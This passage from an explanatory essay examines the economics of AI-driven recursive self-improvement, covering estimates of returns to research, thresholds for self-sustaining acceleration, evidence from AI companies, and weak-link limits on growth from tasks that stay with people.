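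λ and β are much harder to estimate separately. Effort and TFP rose so closely together (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data are about as informative for telling λ from β as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of Jones's equation with random shocks and found λ = 1.3 and β = 5.4, with standard errors of 0.8 and 2.5. Their estimate of r is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06 if λ is positive.

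They could not rule out that λ is zero (p = 0.13), in which case research effort would have no effect on TFP. Research effort and TFP both rising for decades does not show that one drives the other, so using r = 0.32 requires other reasons to believe that research raises productivity. If it does, the exact value of r matters less than one might expect. In the one-technology model with a Cobb-Douglas function, an explosion requires machines to take over 64% of tasks in both production and research if r is 0.32, and 70% if r is 0.25.

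Deciding whose research to count is harder. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they could not measure the corresponding research. Estimates of TFP growth are also uncertain. Bosworth and Collins (2008) put Chinese TFP growth at 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while figures from Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer (2015), who estimate higher Chinese output in 1978, imply growth near zero.

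For chips, Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 5. Chips that double in performance every two years improve by about 41% a year, so with an r of 5, research effort had to grow by about 7% a year to keep up that pace. Guzey and colleagues (2021) argue that Bloom and colleagues' results do not hold under other reasonable measures of research, especially for chips. If the relevant research effort had grown by 15% a year, r would be 2.5, and Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold would become 20%.

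### Chess engines and other software

AI systems could improve software without waiting for new factories. If machines did all software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate only if r were above one.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues measured its efficiency by how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on a shared platform. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the ratio of these growth rates gives an r of 2.4. But the full model, fitted to 255 measurements of efficiency, gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

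The two answers differ because Stockfish was far from a balanced path. With the fitted values of λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, a growth rate of 55% a year should fall by about 17% a year when testing grows by 23% a year. The average growth rate also includes a one-off jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The better estimate puts r a little below one, but the data do not rule out r = 1.

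Estimates for four other kinds of software are much rougher, because Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for overall progress in each and measured research effort by the number of authors who published on the subject.

| Software | Pace of efficiency gains | Simple ratio | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
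| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above one, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below one. The SAT solver estimate also has the weakest source. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual doubling time for hardware with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

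Counting authors also leaves out the computing that researchers used for experiments. If computing grew faster than the number of authors, research effort did too, and r is lower than in the table. The count also errs in the other direction, because the number of authors in a new field grows quickly from a small base, while people outside the field were already doing relevant work. Including those people would slow the measured growth of effort and raise r.

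### Forethought's odds

Forethought starts from these software estimates to judge whether each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The estimates measure how efficiently software does a fixed job, but better software can also do new things, which is a reason to raise r. Limited computing for experiments is a reason to lower it. After both adjustments, Davidson and Houlden (2025) arrive at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson (2025) give 0.5 to 2. Because r is so close to one, Forethought puts the odds that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%.

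If λ is 1 and machines do all software research on fixed hardware, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling of software takes 89% as long as the one before. At the top of the wider range, where r is 3.6, each doubling takes 61% as long. At the bottom, where r is 0.4, it takes 2.8 times as long, so progress soon fades. A lower λ weakens the acceleration, but the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down stays at an r of 1. With λ at 0.5 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes 94% as long.

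For chip technology, Forethought begins with an r of about 5 from the historical record. That estimate falls to 3 if human thought is only 60% of the inputs to chip research. It doubles to 6 because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, then drops to perhaps 4 because returns decline as a technology matures. Some experts think chips are approaching physical limits, which justifies a further cut. The resulting odds of 65% are low for a central estimate that far above one, so Forethought presumably gives the physical limits a good deal of weight.

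Chip production gets the highest probability, 80%, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots increases output further. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Forethought gives the software and chip technology loops together about a 75% chance of sustaining acceleration, and all three loops together about 90%. If the separate odds of 50% and 65% for the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82%. The 75% estimate is lower because all the loops would be weak if extra intelligence turned out to help research very little. These odds don't account for any human decision to slow things down.

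### A threshold for AI research

These estimates describe what would happen if machines did the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham wrote with eight other economists in September 2026, examines how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. The paper defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress in AI that speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing used for training stay constant. This can happen before machines do all the research, and it may be temporary.

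The condition is a product of three factors:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

The first factor is r for algorithms, where research effort combines people, experiments and AI researchers. The second is the percentage by which effort rises when AI becomes one unit more capable. The third is the number of units of capability gained from a 1% improvement in algorithms, multiplied by 100. If the product is above one, an improvement in algorithms leads to a larger one after one trip around the loop.

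The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from models' results on many benchmarks. Historically, a model's score has risen by about 6.5 points each time its training computing grew 2.7-fold, or about 7 points for each tripling. They assume that an algorithm that needs a third of the computing raises the score as much as tripling the computing does, so the third factor is 6.5. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes the first factor, r, equal to 1. The second factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

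The economists had almost no direct evidence on the gain, so they made a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, so the calculation assumes no gain at that point. Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 reported that it multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold rise over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, or about 9%.

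At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. The loop would therefore not sustain itself, but it would more than double any gain from elsewhere. If the software term in Davidson and colleagues' condition were 0.56, the other sectors would have to contribute the remaining 0.44, and automating just under a tenth of the work in chip research would be enough to do so.

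Several corrections lower the 9%. The fourfold gain applies only to people's output, which is one of several inputs to research. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models. If that share is right for research as a whole, a fourfold gain in labor raises total effort 1.6-fold, or 3% a point. In a wider 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point even without the correction for labor's share. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model.

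The gain can also be estimated from spending. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. The paper cites older estimates implying that one ECI point raises effort as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the previous ability. If running AI researchers took a tenth of the budget, one point would raise effort by 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, running them would have to take at least half the budget. No company has published this share. The economists think it is probably still low, but it may be changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share was therefore at most 1% at the start, and it could now be large.

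Other uncertainties could make the loop look stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the economists think the gain per point has been rising. If AI had doubled output over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Throughout the table, research effort triples each year.

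| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | initial training, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | initial training, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | initial training (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's February 2026 estimate of tenfold, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. It would fall short again if research effort had grown more than about 3.7-fold a year, which is plausible because companies have added AI researchers quickly. The paper's conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on taking the two growth rates from the same period. Nobody outside the companies can measure both for 2026. The ratio also assumes a balanced growth path, which a sudden influx of AI researchers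 would disturb.

Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They think the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

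Faster AI research might not speed up the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise output elsewhere. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. An AI system could become extremely good at making training code run faster, and so speed up its own improvement, while getting better only slowly at managing a building site.

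Broad capabilities would also accelerate only if each further improvement in algorithms raised them nearly as much as the last one did. That might not happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace. The economists think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. It could still spread to broad capabilities if, for example, a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples.

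Even progress in algorithms may come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times more efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times more efficient, but making it a hundred times more efficient raises that only to 1.98 times. Progress looks explosive at first and then almost stops unless AI also learns to improve the first stage.

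A METR experiment from July 2026, which the paper describes, shows how such a spurt might end. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people also compete. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at a labor cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, so it only hints that extra spending on AI researchers brings steeply diminishing returns.

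### Code and research inside the companies

AI companies have better data than outsiders, but most of what they publish is about code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

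Neither figure measures research. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Its staff estimated a fourfold gain in a March 2026 poll of 130 people in research teams. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

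Some of the extra code is also work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody had done this, presumably because other work was worth more, so counting the fixes as four years of research would exaggerate their value.

Other steps in a project also limit the gains from faster coding. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and became instantaneous, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

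Its tests of research ability are closer to what the second factor measures. In one, models rewrite a small training program to run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This test measures a narrow capability, because the goal is fixed and the result is easy to check. In another, Claude models suggested the next step in 129 real research sessions that had gone off course, at moments Anthropic had selected where the researcher made a poor choice. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People therefore still had an advantage in deciding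 what to try, at least when they chose well.

Faster progress in AI is not in itself evidence of strong feedback. Anthropic notes that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling about every four months, up from every seven months earlier, but more spending on computing and staff could produce the same acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a condition much like the three-factor one, in which the gain that returns through the loop must exceed the rate at which research gets harder. Extra money speeds up both the gains and the arrival at harder problems, so it does not change whether the condition is met.

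A loop might also cross the threshold well before anyone notices, because gains feed back only when a company finishes a new model. If each improvement led to another 1.2 times as large six months later, the effect of a small head start could grow by at most 44% a year, even with unlimited research effort.

Burtsev also shows that one company's figures can leave out a feedback loop that runs through several companies. Suppose that when either of two companies makes an improvement, its own research returns 0.6 of that improvement to it, and published results, shared tools and departing staff pass 0.5 to the other company. Neither effect would sustain itself alone, but together they return 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Anthropic's gain from its own models could therefore stay below the threshold while the industry as a whole crossed it.

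Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments in their 2025 article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests one in which companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare their progress. Companies could make this cheaper by using AI workers in place of some of the people. An even cheaper version would ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

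## Tasks that stay with people

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the company's code. An economy could have the same problem if machines did most tasks and people still had to do the rest. How much those remaining tasks would limit output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Most of the thresholds for explosive growth in the earlier models are derived with σ equal to exactly one, where no task can cap output, but the evidence suggests that σ is well below one.

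### Weak links

Economists usually describe production from many tasks with the formula

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y₁, Y₂, … are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete. Weighting the tasks by importance does not change the main result. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as its quantity grows, while the other tasks' terms do not change. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if every task but one became infinitely abundant, total output would equal the quantity of that one task. They call such essential tasks *weak links*.

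With σ = 0.5 and two tasks, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. An economy that completes 100 units of each task has an output of 50. If machines raise the first task to 1,000 units, output rises to about 91, and if they raise it to a million, output is still just under 100.

The economist Pascual Restrepo defines a bottleneck more broadly. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), he counts a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the quantity of the task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Tasks in a Cobb-Douglas economy meet this definition because an extra unit of a scarce task becomes ever more valuable, but these tasks do not cap output.

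Jones gives the example of a faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Another example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the fact that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job makes the rest more valuable.

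### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive, an effect economists call *Baumol's cost disease*. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while factories need far fewer hours to make the same goods. Musicians' wages must keep up with factory wages, or few people would become musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. If people do not cut back much on concerts, they spend a growing share of their income on them. The sector that improves fastest then shrinks as a share of spending, and its progress adds less to growth over time.

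Suppose people spend half their income on goods and half on care, with σ = 0.5. Productivity in goods grows by 5% a year, productivity in care stays the same, and workers can move between the two sectors. The economy grows by 2.5% a year at first. After 94 years, workers in goods production are 100 times as productive, but goods are only 9% of spending, and growth has fallen to 0.45% a year. Output can never exceed four times its starting level.

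Aghion and colleagues applied Baumol's idea to AI, suggesting that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". The cost disease also helps with a puzzle in Zeira's model, which implies that more automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income during the twentieth century. When σ is below one, automating more tasks raises capital's share, but better machines lower it because the tasks they do become cheap. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that the two effects can balance, so that growth and capital's share stay steady while automation is still far from complete.

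### What infinite productivity would add

Jones and Tonetti use the formula for output to calculate how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks. Call the output of those tasks N and the output of all the others R, so that

Y^ρ = R^ρ + N^ρ

In competitive markets, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of spending. If the first group has a share s of GDP, then R^ρ = (1−s)·Y^ρ. When N becomes infinite, N^ρ falls to zero and only the R term remains. Output therefore rises to a new level Y′ with Y′^ρ = (1−s)·Y^ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

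Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so cognitive work is about a third of GDP. The table applies the formula to software, to cognitive work, and to an economy where only 5% of tasks, by value, stay with people.

| σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (a third) | 95% of tasks |
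|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | 2.1-fold |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20-fold |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4-fold | 8,000-fold |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

(Jones and Tonetti print 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3.)

These gains assume *infinite* productivity, so they are the most any real system could add if nothing else changed. But that is unlikely, because people who lost their tasks to machines could take up other work. If all cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled what people produce there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. In an economy where people once did every task, automating 95% of them would leave 20 times as many workers for each of the others, and output would rise 72-fold. Retraining on that scale would take time, and some people would not be able to do the remaining work, so the table is a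 better guide to the first years than to the long run.

The same arithmetic means that breakdowns can greatly reduce output. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports Jones and Tonetti's finding that making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive adds less than 1% to output, while making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68% at first. The 68% figure corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, and at 0.3 the loss would be 39%.

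### How well one task replaces another

Nobody has measured σ for the whole economy directly. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which is an upper limit on σ because it reflects two ways a firm can respond when wages rise. The firm can spend more on tasks that machines already do, and it can give machines some tasks that people did before. σ reflects only the first response. The estimates they cite are 0.3 (the mean that Gechert and colleagues favour in a 2022 review of many studies), 0.4 to 0.5 (Young 2025) and 0.5 to 0.7 (Oberfield and Raval 2021). Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their March 2026 draft. A later draft uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes their conclusions.

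Spending on computers is a second piece of evidence. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their costs on it as it became cheaper. The share of income that goes to owners of computers did rise from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers also took over new tasks in this period, which should have raised the share, so the fall is quite good evidence that σ is below one for the tasks computers do. However, the data were published in December 2024 and miss most of the recent spending on AI hardware.

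### Where past growth came from

If weak links matter, past growth must have depended on machines taking over more tasks as well as on better machines. Jones and Tonetti test this on American data since 1950. In their model a person or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment both cost the same. The gain comes later, if the machine goes on improving faster than the worker would have. This leads to

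TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus progress from other sources such as better products. The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks.

To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3% a year in the private business sector. Part of that growth came from automation, because as machines take over tasks, the same workforce is spread over fewer of them. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this adds x/(1−σ) to labour productivity growth. With x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, it adds 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 observed, so the baseline is about −0.1% a year. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, machines must have improved about 3.6 points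 a year faster than people.

Strictly, −0.1 is an upper bound for the baseline and 3.6 is a lower bound for the lead. Both bounds assume that firms automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines.

No statistical agency records the automation rate, x, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, they asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated at ten-year intervals, and took the average. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

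With these numbers they calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Baumol's effect would have made the tasks machines already did ever cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The figure is 28% for agriculture, and in the industries where the calculation stops automation in 1987, it ranges from 20% for computers to 57% for motor vehicles.

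The table shows how the results for the private business sector change with the assumptions.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

The 134% means that productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti leave the last cell blank, but their formula implies a small number. With a lead of 0.1 points and capital's share at 42% or less, the minimum loss is at most 0.04 points a year, or about 3% of TFP growth. The true loss could be much larger. The 87% depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate being roughly right. If the true rate were half as high, most past growth could have come from people getting better at their own tasks and from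 progress unrelated to machines.

The results have also changed between drafts. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti wrote that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated "essentially all" TFP growth, and they warned that their use of ChatGPT was the weak link in their results. Balsinde's summary of their February talk, in *Past Automation and Future*, says that automation accounts for around half of past growth. They still called the March figures preliminary, and the National Bureau of Economic Research published a newer version in November. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times, which would show how consistent its answers are but not whether they are correct.

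### The same limit in research

Research also consists of tasks. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, argues that bottlenecks may limit what AI adds to growth even when it automates research. Like Jones and Tonetti, he uses each task's share of costs in his analysis.

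If AI did half of all research, measured by cost, infinitely well, the formula for infinite productivity implies that research effort would only double at σ = 0.5 and rise by 35% at σ = 0.3. With returns to research of 0.32, the estimate for the United States economy, technology would eventually improve by 25% or 10%, respectively. To raise research effort tenfold at σ = 0.3, AI would have to take over more than 99.5% of research, or 80% if laboratories moved the money they saved into the remaining tasks. How easily researchers and equipment can move to new work therefore matters about as much as σ does.

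### Forecasts for the next decade

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a different method and forecasts that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, which is less than 0.1 points a year. It relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, which Liang Jie (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese essay on economists' forecasts. Under this result, the productivity gain equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI saved 13% on tasks that make up 5% of costs, TFP would rise by 0.65%.

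For savings this small, σ hardly matters. The forecast is low because Acemoglu expects AI to affect few tasks and to save little on each. Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of these assumptions in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade. The tenfold difference shows how much the forecasts depend on judgements about which tasks AI can do and how much it saves.

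More recent forecasts assume much more capable AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline. The weak-link formula gives numbers of a similar size. If machines became infinitely good at all cognitive work over ten years, at σ = 0.3, the 19% gain would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, and the 48% gain, with workers moving to other tasks, would add 4.

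### New goods and new ways of working

The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but people can stop buying things that are expensive to produce. A string quartet takes as long to play as it ever did, but millions of people can listen to a recording instead of going to a concert. If new goods were close substitutes for old ones that need a lot of labour, the old ones would not hold back output.

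Jones and Tonetti discuss a version of their model in which people invent new varieties of goods that require new tasks. They say it gave many of the same predictions but was much more complicated, so they left it for future research. In the model they use, new methods count as better ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The share of income that goes to computers has fallen despite the new digital goods of the past 25 years, which is some evidence against easy replacement. But closer substitutes, such as robots that provide care, could still appear in future.

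Coey (2026) raises a related objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks at the same rate, but real companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. Baumol's effect strengthens the objection, because the tasks that hold back output also take a growing share of spending, which makes them more profitable to automate. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find a similar result in a model where machines improve through data. When tasks are complements, machines improve fast enough at the edge of what they can do for automation to keep spreading. This outweighs Baumol's effect, so capital's share of income rises.

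Coey also doubts that each task is done either by a machine or by a person. If AI helped a nurse look after twice as many patients, it would ease a weak link without replacing the nurse. Jones and Tonetti's accounting seems to count against this, because it finds that people got almost no better at their own tasks despite 70 years of better tools. But that finding also depends on the automation rate, and if that rate were halved, the improvement could have been as high as 1.1% a year.

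### Machines that can learn any task

Estimates of σ come from decades in which each machine did a narrow set of tasks. A tractor cannot be switched to bookkeeping when bookkeeping becomes the bottleneck, but a general-purpose AI system might be. If it could, firms would quickly move scarce tasks to machines, and the elasticity between capital and labour could rise far above one even if σ stayed at 0.3. Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering once people no longer do the tasks that hold back output. Other things, such as energy, would then limit output.

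Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with this in principle. If machines can do every task, growth explodes however small σ is, but if even 5% of tasks stay with people forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. A low σ therefore limits growth only while some essential tasks still need people.

Bayesian Investor concedes that people may keep some jobs, perhaps dementia care or professional sport, but says that industrial expansion does not depend on those jobs. This argument is reasonable for investment, since robots could keep building factories and more robots without nurses, but it is weaker for living standards. If people value care and cannot easily replace it with goods, each further increase in goods would add less to their welfare.

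The remaining disagreement is about which tasks machines will be able to do, and when. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classrooms and helping confused dementia patients through the night.

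## How fast the remaining tasks are automated

How fast output grows before machines can do every task depends on how quickly the remaining tasks pass from people to machines.

The weak-link formula gives the connection. Let h be the share of tasks that people still do, so that h = 1 − f. Suppose machines are already so productive at their own tasks that only the human ones limit output. If L workers divide themselves among a share h of the tasks, each task gets L/h workers. Keeping only the human terms in the formula gives

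Y^ρ = h·(L/h)^ρ, so Y = L·h^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.3, halving h, the share of tasks that people do, raises output 2.7-fold, because the same people do twice as much of each remaining task and half as many tasks are bottlenecks. If h falls by a fraction x each year, output per person grows at x/(1−σ) plus the rate at which people improve at their own tasks. The table leaves out that improvement.

| Yearly fall in the human share (x) | Time for the share to halve | Growth at σ = 0.2 | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.5 |
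|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 years | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4% | 17 years | 5% | 5.7% | 8% |
| 10% | 7 years | 12.5% | 14% | 20% |
| 21% | 3.3 years | 26% | 30% | 42% |

These rates are upper limits, since machines may be scarce too. The first row uses Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American business since 1950, and the second uses their estimate for the computer industry. It matters a lot that σ is below one, but within the range of published estimates, its exact value matters much less than x does.

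### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti rank tasks by how good machines are at them relative to people, and their three cases differ in what they assume about the last tasks in the ranking. In the first case, machines cannot do the last few tasks at all, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

In the second case, machines can do even the last task, however badly. As the rest of the economy grows, wages rise until even a poor machine costs less than a person. Machines therefore take over every task by some definite date, output becomes BK, and growth explodes because research keeps raising B. This case requires only that machines can do every task at some price, even if people do some tasks better.

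In the third case, machines get steadily worse towards the end of the list, and their ability reaches zero only at the last task. People always have something left to do, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti built examples of this case in which growth explodes and others in which it doesn't.

### Simulating the next decades

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy to see how soon the three cases diverge. Research in this economy is paid for out of output, so automating production automates research as well. The figures here come from Version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, λ at 1 and β at 3, with population growth of 1% and investment of 20% of output. They choose the shape of the task list so that the automated share of tasks matches their measurements, rising from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They produce the three cases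 by changing only the end of the list.

They run this model twice. In the first run, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in American business as a whole. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
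| Human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

In the first run, the three cases are indistinguishable for 75 years. They begin to differ when the human share falls to about 3%. The share was 19% in 2023, and if it fell by 1.7% a year it would take more than a century to reach that level. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so the paths separate somewhat sooner. Even with a century of data like the last century's, economists could therefore be unable to tell whether growth would explode or fade.

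The second run is harder to treat as a forecast because it starts with growth at more than twice the actual economy's rate, as if the whole economy had already begun to improve like computers. If that change came later, income would also become infinite later. Jones and Tonetti describe the two runs as extremes and expect the real transition to mix them.

The numbers have changed with each draft. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti ran a single simulation with σ = 0.5, in which output was 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. In May, Jones showed revised figures under the name "Moore's Law Everywhere". Growth in the fast run now reached 13%, which happens in 2040 according to Bayesian Investor. The forecast for the first 40 years of the slow run has changed little between drafts, but the fast run is sensitive to small revisions.

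### A measure of increasing returns

The long-run verdict has changed more. In the third case, where the human share shrinks towards zero, Jones and Tonetti calculate whether growth explodes from a single number:

Φ = (λ/β) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1−s))

θ_K is the percentage by which machines improve at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and θ_L is the same figure for people. In the slow run they are 4.13 and 0.5. The last symbol, s, is the share of income that capital eventually earns, about 36%.

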